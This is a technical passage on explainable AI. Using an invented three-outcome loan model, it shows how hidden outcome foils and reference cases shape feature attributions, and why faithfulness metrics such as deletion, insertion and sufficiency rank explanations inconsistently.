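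In the 2023 analysis, some methods, including PATTERN, give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. Zero is right for someone who wants to know which features are related to repayment, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the officer's strictness, because the model does use it. Haufe and colleagues raise a similar issue about hiring, where a large attribution to an applicant's sex may mean either that the model uses sex to predict performance or that it is removing the influence of sex from another feature.

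### The dispute in 2026

Several groups of researchers have concluded that explainable AI needs new foundations, but they disagree about what those should be. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the field's conflicting metrics and failed tests come from neglecting an existing ground truth, the causal model of the relevant system. He offers a proof that the true structural model is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions, assuming among other things that there are no unmeasured common causes. He also argues that the model is necessary for answering them. The sufficiency result is not very surprising, because Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true structural model. He acknowledges that the difficulty is finding that model.

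Haufe and colleagues propose starting from what a particular user needs to know, then defining the problem formally, and only then designing a method. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) also call for definitions and falsifiable claims before new methods. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample, so the figures are approximate, but the gap between them is wide. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance through methods that came before any theory because it had measurable gains in predictive performance to guide it, while explainability has no comparable sign of progress.

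Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if a post-hoc explanation were known to match a black-box model completely, the model would no longer be a black box. Any explanation of a model that is still a black box is therefore either unfaithful or not known to be faithful, so an attribution is at best a hypothesis. They would rather have experts verify a system's predictions, and they would limit analysis of its internals to technical claims about the model. The camps overlap, since Haufe and Karimi are both among the paper's authors.

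A good defense of explanations of the model itself is that, if an attribution is a hypothesis about a classifier, we can test it experimentally with exact interventions. Karimi similarly describes *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal components produce its output, as exact causal discovery on the model's computations. However, a network may have billions of components, far more than a person can follow. This defense does not extend to claims about who will repay or what an applicant should do, because those require a causal model of the world. But it is enough for the applicant's question about why the software declined her, which verifying the model's predictions would not answer.

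Running the loan model eight times answers every such question. But a model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs, so an auditor has to choose which ones to compare with the applicant's.

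## Where does a foil enter an attribution method?

Before an attribution method can produce any numbers, someone must choose which model output to divide among the features and which other input to compare the applicant's file with. The output determines the outcome foil, and the other input is the reference case. Both choices are easy to miss because software can make them by default.

### Explaining a score or a margin

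The decline score is a weighted sum, so when we compare two people, each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between their values for that feature. If the applicant's reference case has no adverse features, the contributions are the weights themselves, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 6, which is the difference between the applicant's decline score of 6 and the reference case's score of 0.

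In a neural network, the *gradient* at each input takes the place of a linear model's weights. It lists the rates at which an output changes as each feature increases. Many attribution methods compute gradients by *back-propagation*, which works backwards from the output through the network's layers. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, criticise most of these methods for starting from the score of only one class. They point out that in a linear model, adding the same amount to a feature's weight in every class changes that feature's attribution but not the predictions. For example, if we added 10m to all three of the lender's formulas, every applicant would get the same probabilities and outcome as before, but missed payments would contribute 12 to the decline score instead of 2.

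Margins do not have this problem, since the extra 10m cancels out. Subtracting the original formulas gives:

- decline − referral = −1 + 2m + 0.5h
- decline − approval = −4 + 3.5d + 2.5m + 4h

With the same reference case, the contributions are again the weights, so each of the three outputs has a different top feature.

Attribution is less confusing for a model with two outcomes. Such a model can compute a single score and convert it to a probability. Wang and Wang show that this score plays the same role as the difference between two class scores, so an attribution to the score is already contrastive.

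Explaining class scores is still useful for locating the object in a photograph. In Wang and Wang's experiments, these explanations did so better than explanations of probabilities, though they were worse at distinguishing one class from another. A developer who wants to check whether a classifier relies on the bird or on the branch behind it may need to explain only the class score.

### The foil hidden in a probability

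It might seem that we could avoid choosing a foil by explaining the probability of decline, 0.816. But the softmax function computes that probability from all three scores, so the alternatives are still in it. To see how, write s for a class score, p for a probability and A for the fact. The logarithm of the fact's probability is

log p_A = s_A − log Σₖ e^(sₖ)

where the sum covers every outcome, including A. Taking the gradient (written ∇) gives

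∇log p_A = ∇s_A − Σₖ pₖ ∇sₖ

The probabilities add up to 1, so we can replace ∇s_A with Σₖ pₖ ∇s_A and combine the two sums. The term for A itself is zero, which leaves

∇log p_A = Σ pₖ ∇(s_A − sₖ), summed over the outcomes other than A

Each term is the gradient of a margin, multiplied by the probability of the foil in that margin. An explanation of a probability is therefore a mixture of contrastive explanations, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

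For the declined applicant, referral has a probability of 0.182 and approval 0.002. Referral therefore gets about 99% of the weight, and the gradient for high debt, missed payments and the short history is

0.182 × (0, 2, 0.5) + 0.002 × (3.5, 2.5, 4) ≈ (0.007, 0.369, 0.099)

If she wanted to know why the model did not approve her, this answer would mislead her. It makes her debt look almost irrelevant, although the debt contributes 3.5 points to the margin against approval. Using the probability instead of its logarithm doesn't help, because that only multiplies all three numbers by 0.816.

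The mixture also varies between applicants. For the two other combinations of features that the model declines, referral gets 73% of the weight and approval 27%. A lender that explained "the probability of decline" to everyone would therefore be comparing decline with slightly different mixtures of referral and approval, and applicants couldn't tell this from their letters.

Wang and Wang reach the same result from the other direction. Their method, *weighted contrast*, takes the attribution for the fact and subtracts the attributions for the other classes, weighted by a softmax over those classes. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the probability. They compare it with two simpler schemes. *Mean contrast* subtracts the plain average of the other classes, and *max contrast* subtracts only the highest-scoring one. In the loan model the three schemes produce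 these contributions:

| Scheme | High debt | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contrast | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.04 | 2.01 | 0.54 |

Wang and Wang found that, with 200 bird species, mean contrast barely changed the explanation because the other classes largely cancelled out. Max contrast ignored every class except the strongest alternative. Weighted contrast avoids both faults, but it is a poor choice for someone who already has a particular foil in mind.

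Wang and Wang also complain that researchers rarely say whether they are explaining a class score or a probability. Classifiers built with PyTorch, a common programming library, usually leave out the final softmax step, so popular explanation tools often explain the class score even when a method's inventors meant it for the probability. Two people can therefore apply the same method to the same model, with one explaining the score and the other the probability.

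### Compared with whom?

*Integrated Gradients*, one of the methods that Wang and Wang say this has happened to, also needs a reference case, or baseline. The method follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. For a model output F, the contribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). The first factor makes the contribution zero for any feature with the same value in both cases, however much the model relies on it. For example, if the baseline is an all-black image, the black pixels in a photograph get a contribution of zero.

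The choice of reference case, or baseline, can change a hidden outcome foil. We can apply Integrated Gradients to the log probability of decline by letting the loan features take values between 0 and 1. If the baseline is an applicant with no adverse features, approval has 95% of the foils' weight at the start of the line from the baseline to the applicant, and referral has 99% at the end. The contributions are about 1.4 for the short history, 1.3 for missed payments and 1.1 for high debt. The gradient at the applicant's own file put missed payments far ahead, but the short history comes first here because the margin against approval has more influence when the whole line is counted.

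Another family of methods uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model output. The features join one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins.

For example, suppose the output is 1 if the model declines and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is an applicant with no adverse features. The three features can be added in six orders. If high debt is added first and missed payments second, the outcome goes from approval to referral to decline, so missed payments change the output from 0 to 1. They do this in four of the six orders, and high debt and the short history do it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for missed payments and 1/6 for each of the others. The outcome foil here is "anything except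 decline", which does not distinguish approval from referral.

A feature that has not joined yet still needs a value, since the model can't run on an incomplete file. In the example, that value came from one reference applicant. SHAP, the best-known algorithm of this kind, takes values from many cases, called the *background data*. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove that several methods, including a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, average the Shapley values computed against each background case separately. The attribution therefore depends on whom the lender puts in the background data. Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately.

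The proof does not cover the original formulation of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. Merrick and Taly illustrate how this differs from KernelSHAP with a moving company whose model hires all men and no women. All the applicants who are good at lifting are men. For a man who is a good lifter, the original formulation attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, although the model ignores lifting. KernelSHAP attributes 0.10 to his sex and 0 to his lifting, which is the result an auditor looking for sex discrimination would want.

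Merrick and Taly also tried different reference cases on a real loan dataset from Lending Club, an American lender. Their model estimated the risk of default and gave one rejected borrower with a high income a score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, who averaged 0.14, her number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, who averaged 0.05, these three features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and recently opened accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11. The shift is modest and concerns a single borrower, but someone who saw only the first comparison could easily conclude that her income and debts had played no part.

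Averaging over a large background can hide even more. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution but the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its effect was positive relative to some reference hours and negative relative to others. The average is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15, compared with 0 to 5.1 for the whole test set.

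Unsuitable reference cases can also distort an attribution. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000. When they drew the reference values uniformly from the whole possible range, capital gains received nearly all of the attribution. Almost every artificial reference case had capital gains, whereas the person in question and more than 90% of the people in the dataset had none.

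Comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones is not quite the same as naming approval as the outcome foil. Suppose we use the two kinds of applicant the invented lender approves as the background, and they are equally common. The short history then contributes 1 to the decline score, the same as missed payments and less than high debt. But it contributes 4 to the margin against approval, more than either of the others. This is because a short history also takes 3 points off the approval score, and the decline score doesn't include those points, whichever applicants we use for comparison.

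A contrastive attribution therefore needs both an outcome foil and a reference case. The table shows how they combine for the declined applicant. The alternative reference case is her approved neighbour, who has also missed payments but has neither of the other problems.

| Output | Reference case | High debt | Missed payments | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline score | no adverse features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
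| Margin against referral | no adverse features | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Margin against approval | no adverse features | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Decline score | neighbour | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Margin against referral | neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin against approval | neighbour | 3.5 | 0 | 4 | 7.5 |

The missed payments contribute nothing in the last three rows because the two applicants share them. The model also scores decline above referral for the neighbour, by 2 points to 1, so comparing the applicant with him explains only half a point of her margin for decline over referral.

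Some of the literature treats contrast only as a matter of the outcome. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *pointwise* explanations, which answer questions such as "Why husky?", from contrastive ones, which answer questions such as "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?", and it classifies Integrated Gradients as pointwise. That is reasonable if the output is a class score, although the method still compares the photograph with a baseline. If the output is a probability, the method has an outcome foil too. The paper's scheme also usefully allows the foil to be a group, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?" A lender's equivalent is "Why decline rather than anything else?"

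### Methods built for a named foil

The need for outcome foils is easy to see in image classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class score backwards through a network and divides it among the pixels. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) describes an image of a zebra and an elephant for which LRP highlighted both animals, whether it was explaining "zebra" or "elephant". A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra".

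Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map over an image, has a similar weakness. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a model assigned a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for "albatross" and 0.731 for "northern fulmar". They blurred the regions that each heat map marked as evidence against "albatross", which should have raised its probability. With Grad-CAM's map, it fell to 0.013, because most of the bird's features supported both species but supported "fulmar" more. With the weighted-contrast map, it rose to 0.835.

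In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments and largely confirmed the results. On bird photographs with two strong candidate classes, the runner-up began with 29% of the pair's combined probability. Keeping only the regions that favoured the runner-up raised this to 46% with Grad-CAM and 76% with weighted contrast. The original paper reported 41% and 78%. We should expect weighted contrast to have an advantage on this test, because the test measures probability and the method explains probability. Eriksson and colleagues also extended the method to vision transformers, a newer type of image model. But their heat maps did not look like the published ones, they found an error in an equation, and they had to ask Wang and Wang for the correct value of one experimental setting.

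A more recent method, *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025), uses as foils the three classes that the model has most often confused with the fact. It averages their gradients and removes the component along this average from the fact's gradient. To test whether heat maps differ between classes, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for each image's two most probable classes. For Grad-CAM, they could not show that the typical overlap was below half on three of the four networks they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CASE did better on this test on all four. On one network, however, erasing the pixels highlighted by two of the older methods reduced the model's confidence more than erasing those highlighted by CASE.

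Removing a component is different from subtracting a score, and in the loan model the difference matters when the foil is approval. The gradient of the decline score is (3, 2, 1) and that of the referral score is (3, 0, 0.5). With referral as the only foil, the CASE step gives about (−0.1, 2.0, 0.5), which is close to the gradient of the margin. The gradient of the approval score is (−0.5, −0.5, −3), and with approval as the foil the result is about (2.7, 1.7, −0.7). The short history now comes last, although it contributes most to the margin against approval. CASE is designed to remove evidence that similar classes share, but approval and decline depend on opposite evidence, so the same operation removes much of what separates them.

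Jacovi and colleagues isolate the contrast inside the network instead. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies a list of numbers representing the input, h, by a list of weights for each class. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a direction, u, and only the part of h that lies along u affects which of the two classes scores higher. Their method keeps that part and discards the rest:

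C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

In the loan model, the direction that separates decline from referral has a weight of 0 for high debt, so the projection discards the debt but leaves the margin unchanged.

Jacovi and colleagues tested the method on a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral. Such models tend to predict "follows" when the sentences share many words. They removed the information about shared words and measured how much this reduced the probability of "follows" as a share of the combined probability of "follows" and the foil. The share fell by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". Shared words therefore help explain why the model chose "follows" rather than "neutral", but not why it chose "follows" rather than "contradicts". The removal technique can show only that the final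 layer did not use the information, so earlier layers may still have used it.

All of these methods except Shapley values need access to the model's internals. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The method generates or samples cases, gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant's, and trains a decision tree to predict whether the model will give the foil. It then finds the branch that contains the applicant and the nearest branch that leads to the foil. The explanation consists of the conditions on which the two branches differ.

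If the foil is referral, a tree for the loan model can split first on missed payments. Everyone who has missed payments goes to a "not referral" branch, and the nearest referral branch contains people with high debt and no missed payments. The applicant already has high debt, so the explanation is that the model would have referred her if she had missed no payments. If the foil is approval, the tree needs to split only on debt and credit history, so missed payments drop out, as they did under Miller's definition. The tree shows the changes needed for a different outcome, while an attribution also counts features that move the score but aren't needed to change the outcome.

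On three standard datasets, the explanations averaged only 1.33 conditions, and the trees' agreement with the models they imitated averaged 0.93 out of 1. The method is not symmetrical, because a tree trained to recognise referral can differ from one trained to recognise decline. In all the tests the foil was the second most likely class, which van der Waa and colleagues concede may not be the contrast the user wants. For the declined applicant that class would be referral, which also makes up most of the hidden foil in her probability.

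### Language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, choosing each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of many thousands. Each choice therefore has thousands of possible foils. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) divides the log-probability of a whole answer among the words of the prompt. By the derivation above, this contrasts each token in the answer with every other token in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, which change with each new token. A word in the prompt may get a high attribution because it made a different answer less likely, or merely because it made a synonym less likely.

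Other recent work differs in its reference cases. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a fixed response given the original prompt and again with selected tokens masked, then divides the difference among those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the prompt with a version in which the token at one position could be any token in the vocabulary. The two methods may well give the same token different attributions, since one compares it with a mask and the other with every possible replacement.

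One can also name the outcome foil. In 2022, Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig used contrastive explanations to ask why a language model predicted one word rather than another. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the approach in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to investigate mistakes on standard tests. They looked for the first token at which a model went wrong, paired it with a better alternative, and divided the difference between the two tokens' scores among the input tokens.

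In one example the instructions forbade commas, but a small model wrote a comma where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, but the attribution showed that it had not. In a larger model from the same family, the word did count against it. The method was less successful with mathematics, where it left many errors unexplained. For instance, it did not show why a model continued a decimal with 0 rather than 1.

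Suitable foils were hard to find. Tan and colleagues accepted an alternative token only if substituting it led the model back toward a correct answer, and only if the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. They found such pairs for 41% of failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% in the tests of coding, following instructions and longer tasks with software tools. The invented lender avoids this difficulty because its model has just two outcomes besides decline, and a letter to the applicant could explain both margins.

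## How are attributions scored, and against what reference case?

An auditor can check an attribution for the loan model against the model's formulas. For a large neural network, the usual check is to alter the input, run the network again and see whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

Researchers have turned this idea into many formulas. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on grading explanations and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. The best-known metrics for attributions are *single-class metrics*, which use only the model's score for the predicted outcome. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight of them have the same three parts: a set of comparison inputs, a rule for assessing the model's response to each input, and a rule for combining the assessments into one number.

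In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the predicted outcome, which can be a class score or a probability. For a set of features S, s(x without S) is the score after we replace the features in S, and s(only S) is the score after we replace all the others. In the loan model, replacing a feature means setting it to 0 until we consider other choices.

### Removing features and restoring them

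A *deletion* test replaces the features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, which is roughly their average. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall early, so a small area is good. An *insertion* test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good. Both tests come from image classification, where the features are pixels. The original deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, and the original insertion test started from a blurred copy of the image.

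We can run both tests on the declined applicant. The table gives the areas for three ways of ranking her features, with the full width of the curve set to 1.

| Ranking | Deletion, decline score | Deletion, probability of decline | Insertion, probability of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, payments, history | 2.33 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| payments, history, debt | 3.33 | 0.325 | 0.451 |
| history, payments, debt | 3.67 | 0.423 | 0.486 |

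Three features can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking in the table is the best of the six in one column. Ranking high debt first gives the best deletion result on the decline score but the worst on the probability of decline. Removing the debt also lowers the referral score, so the probability falls only from 0.816 to 0.766. The insertion test starts with an applicant who has no adverse features, for whom approval is by far the strongest alternative. At this point, restoring the short history raises the probability of decline the most, because it lowers the approval score by 3 points. Neither test is defined with an outcome foil, but scoring by probability introduces an implicit one, which changes along the curve.

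The area also doesn't show the curve's shape. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares a new attribution map with an older one, occlusion, which covers parts of an image to see how much they matter. The occlusion maps produced steeper curves at first, but the new maps overtook them after about 20% of the pixels. Someone who reads only the few most important features may care more about the first part of the curve, but the area gives every part the same weight. Deletion and insertion can also favour different kinds of map. In tests on image segmentation, where a model labels each region of a picture, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tended to favour broader maps and ranked the methods differently from deletion.

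The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is a close relative of deletion. It averages the drop in the score over the first L steps, including step 0, when nothing has changed yet:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [s(x) − s(x without Sₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here Sₖ is the set of the k features with the highest attributions. The original experiments replaced 9 × 9 squares of pixels with random values, then averaged over the random draws and many images. On the applicant's decline score, with L = 3, the ranking that starts with debt gets (0 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 3.5, and the reverse ranking gets 2.5.

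*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* grade a *rationale*, which is a set of features that an explanation names without giving them numbers. We can turn an attribution into a rationale R by taking its top few features. The metrics are:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were designed for text, where the features are words or parts of words and s is the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale, while low sufficiency is good because it means the rationale supports the prediction by itself. Some versions average the result over rationales of several lengths, from the highest-ranked 1% of the text to the highest-ranked 50%.

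If we use the decline score, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank rationales of equal length the same way. The score is a weighted sum, so removing a feature loses the same points that keeping only that feature retains. But if we use the probability of decline, the two metrics rank the applicant's features differently. Removing missed payments lowers the probability by 0.443, compared with 0.151 for the short history and 0.050 for high debt, so "missed payments" has the best comprehensiveness. But it has the worst sufficiency, because an applicant with only missed payments has a 0.171 probability of decline, compared with 0.186 for one with only high debt and 0.274 for one with only a short history.

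The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) adds random noise to the top-ranked features instead of removing them. It measures the absolute change in the predicted probability, averaged over the noise and over different numbers of features. A large change is good. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) adds the noise to the remaining features, so a small change is good. Both metrics ignore the direction of the change, so noise that makes a refusal more likely counts as much as noise that makes it less likely. Because the noise is random, both metrics compare the applicant with many slightly different applicants rather than with one fixed reference case.

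### Checking the numbers in an attribution

All the metrics so far use an attribution only to rank or select features. Two others use its numbers. *Infidelity* treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the score will fall when the input changes, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from that feature. The tester chooses the distribution of changes to average over. Suppose we set each of the applicant's features to 0 in turn and measure the change in the decline score. The attribution (3, 2, 1) for debt, payments and history predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The attribution (0, 2, 0.5) has an infidelity of (9 + 0 + 0.25) / 3, or about 3.1, although it is the correct attribution for her margin against referral.

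*Faithfulness correlation* replaces random, equal-sized sets of features with baseline values. It then calculates the correlation between the drop in the score and the sum of the replaced features' attributions. Because correlation ignores scale, the attributions (30, 20, 10) get a perfect 1, just like (3, 2, 1), if we replace one feature at a time. But the infidelity of (30, 20, 10) is 378.

Shanklin and colleagues sort the metrics into three groups. *Correspondence* metrics test whether the attribution's numbers match the changes in the score. *Dependence* metrics test whether the score moves when we disturb the features the explanation identifies. *Retained support and invariance* metrics test whether those features are enough to keep the score high, or whether the score stays the same when we disturb the others.

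| Group | Metric | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Perturbed copies of the input | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Drop in score, paired with summed attributions | Correlation |
| Dependence | Deletion and AOPC | Top features replaced, in growing numbers | Drop in score | Mean |
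| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Drop in score | One comparison, or a mean over lengths |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise added to top features | Absolute change | Mean |
| Retained support | Insertion | Top features restored, in growing numbers | Score | Mean |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Drop in score (low is good) | One comparison, or a mean over lengths |
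| Retained support | PGU | Noise added to the other features | Absolute change (low is good) | Mean |

### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by another. Their example has four binary features, all equal to 1, and a score of 20. Replacing one feature with 0 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The score never rises when a feature changes from 1 to 0, so such a rise can't explain the reversals.

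It does rely on features working together. Removing the first feature alone costs 12 points, but keeping only the first two leaves a score of just 1. Keeping only the second and third leaves 7, keeping only the third and fourth leaves 6, and keeping only the first and fourth leaves 5. The proof compares three attributions, and takes the top two features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
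|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution predicts the effect of each single removal perfectly but does worst on the other two metrics. Any two of the three metrics rank at least one pair of these attributions in opposite orders. Dividing all the scores by 20 would turn them into valid probabilities without changing the rankings.

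### An incomplete requirement or a noisy measurement?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an *incompletely specified* requirement. A list of features does not determine what the explanation claims about the model. "Because of your missed payments" could mean that the refusal depended on them, which is true of the applicant, because without them the model would have referred her. It could also mean that they were enough for a refusal, which is false, because the model approves people whose only adverse feature is missed payments. Comprehensiveness roughly tests the first claim, and sufficiency the second. On this view, an auditor should decide what the explanation is for and justify a metric for that purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for American credit notices.

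A rival view is that the metrics all measure a single quantity, faithfulness, but do so imperfectly. On this view, their disagreements are errors, and the remedy is to find the most reliable metric. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) take this approach to satellite and aerial images in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. They use a procedure called MetaQuantus to check how metrics respond to minor perturbations and to disruptive changes, then use the most reliable metrics to choose between attribution methods.

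Reliability matters whichever reading is right, because a metric that gives a different answer each time is useless. But the noise reading cannot explain the four-feature example, where the metrics disagree even though every number is exact, or the applicant's case, which involved no sampling. Shanklin and colleagues also cite a study by Richard Tomsett and others, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for image attributions and found that they did not all measure the same notion of fidelity. Scientists normally check an instrument against known values, but Dembinsky and colleagues note that explanations have no such ground truth, because establishing it would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

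Disagreement is more plausibly noise when it comes from smaller choices within a metric. Two testers may agree on which comparison inputs they want and disagree only about how to approximate them. Shanklin and colleagues accept that disagreement over the value used to replace a removed feature may or may not be noise, depending on the setting.

### Removal is replacement

The value that replaces a removed feature is a reference case, like the baseline in an attribution method. For the applicant's results, these values came from an imaginary person with no adverse features. If we take them instead from her approved neighbour, who has also missed payments, then removing the applicant's missed payments replaces a 1 with a 1, and the probability of decline doesn't change. With the imaginary person as the reference, it fell by 0.443, the largest drop of the three features.

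For a lender, this is meaningful because each replacement corresponds to a sensible question. One compares the applicant with somebody who has a clean record, and the other compares her with her neighbour. A black square in a photograph is harder to interpret, because somebody who covers part of a picture usually wants to know what the model would do without that part, and black is only a stand-in for its absence.

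Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the stand-in matters. Using a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, they compared more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on more than 2,000 photographs. They repeated the comparison with 11 replacements, or *fills*: zeros, a random colour, two kinds of random noise, the mean and median colours of the dataset, the mean colour of the photograph, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the fill that, as Picard and colleagues point out, someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

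The problem exists even for a model that is just a weighted sum. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the score by the feature's weight times its value, so the best deletion order starts with the largest product. If we add random noise instead, the average change is the weight times the average noise, regardless of the feature's original value. For example, if one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5, replacing with zeros changes the score more for the second feature, but adding the same average noise changes it more for the first. An attribution method that multiplies weights by values therefore suits replacement with zeros, while one that reports the weights alone suits added noise.

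Insertion seemed much steadier than deletion, and its ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable across fills on 14,000 explanations for the ResNet50. Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to a flaw in the metric. An insertion test starts from an image that is all fill, unlike the photographs the network learned from. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, so methods score well mainly by quickly restoring a familiar-looking picture. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. When they repeated the tests on a vision transformer with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion became slightly unstable too.

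Stefan Blücher and others proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, partly to make rankings less dependent on the fill. Picard and colleagues tested this combination, called the *symmetric relevance gain*, on 12 methods with 10 fills and found that it still depended on the fill. They suggest that the earlier study found more stability because its fills removed relatively little information.

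### Inputs unlike the training data

Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill should remove information without making the image *out-of-distribution*, or too unlike the training data. They measured information removal by how far the class scores fell, and unlikeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the 11 fills did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. The network also confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of certain fills, so those fills were not neutral.

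Unrealistic inputs make a falling score ambiguous, because the tester may have removed evidence the model was using, or the model may be performing poorly on an input unlike its training data. The score can also rise. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of an aerial image that a model had labelled as agricultural land with a probability of 0.90, the probability rose to 0.99. With most of the image black, it was still 0.38. They add that zero is a particularly poor fill value for some sensors, since in a thermal image, for instance, it has no physical meaning.

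Loan files can be unrealistic too. Suppose the lender also recorded how many loans an applicant had taken out. If we set this number to 0 and left her missed payments at 1, the file would describe someone who had missed a payment on a loan that never existed. The invented model would still behave predictably, but a neural network trained on real files might not.

An earlier answer, proposed by Sara Hooker and others in 2019, was to retrain the model. In their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester replaces the features with the highest attributions throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has learned from altered inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar to it, and a loss of accuracy suggests that the replaced features carried useful information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen,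 2026) reports that Hooker's study found several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

But ROAR measures how accurately a model can predict when retrained without certain features, while the auditor wants to know what the lender's existing model did. If nearly everyone with high debt also had a short history, a retrained model might predict just as accurately without the debt column. Debt would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the model that declined the applicant gives it a weight of 3. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their three-part analysis because it alters the model as well as the input.

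Other solutions keep the original model. One option is to have a generative model fill each gap with something realistic, but Picard and colleagues warn against this. They imagine a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If an attribution correctly identifies the snow, the generative model will replace it with more snow, and the classifier's score won't fall.

Their own remedy is a separate fill for every network. Optimisation searches for an image that makes the input to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image contains no evidence the network can use. This fill balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the 11 others. It looks very different from one network to another, and the search may not find the best possible image. A better balance also does not prove that the resulting rankings are correct.

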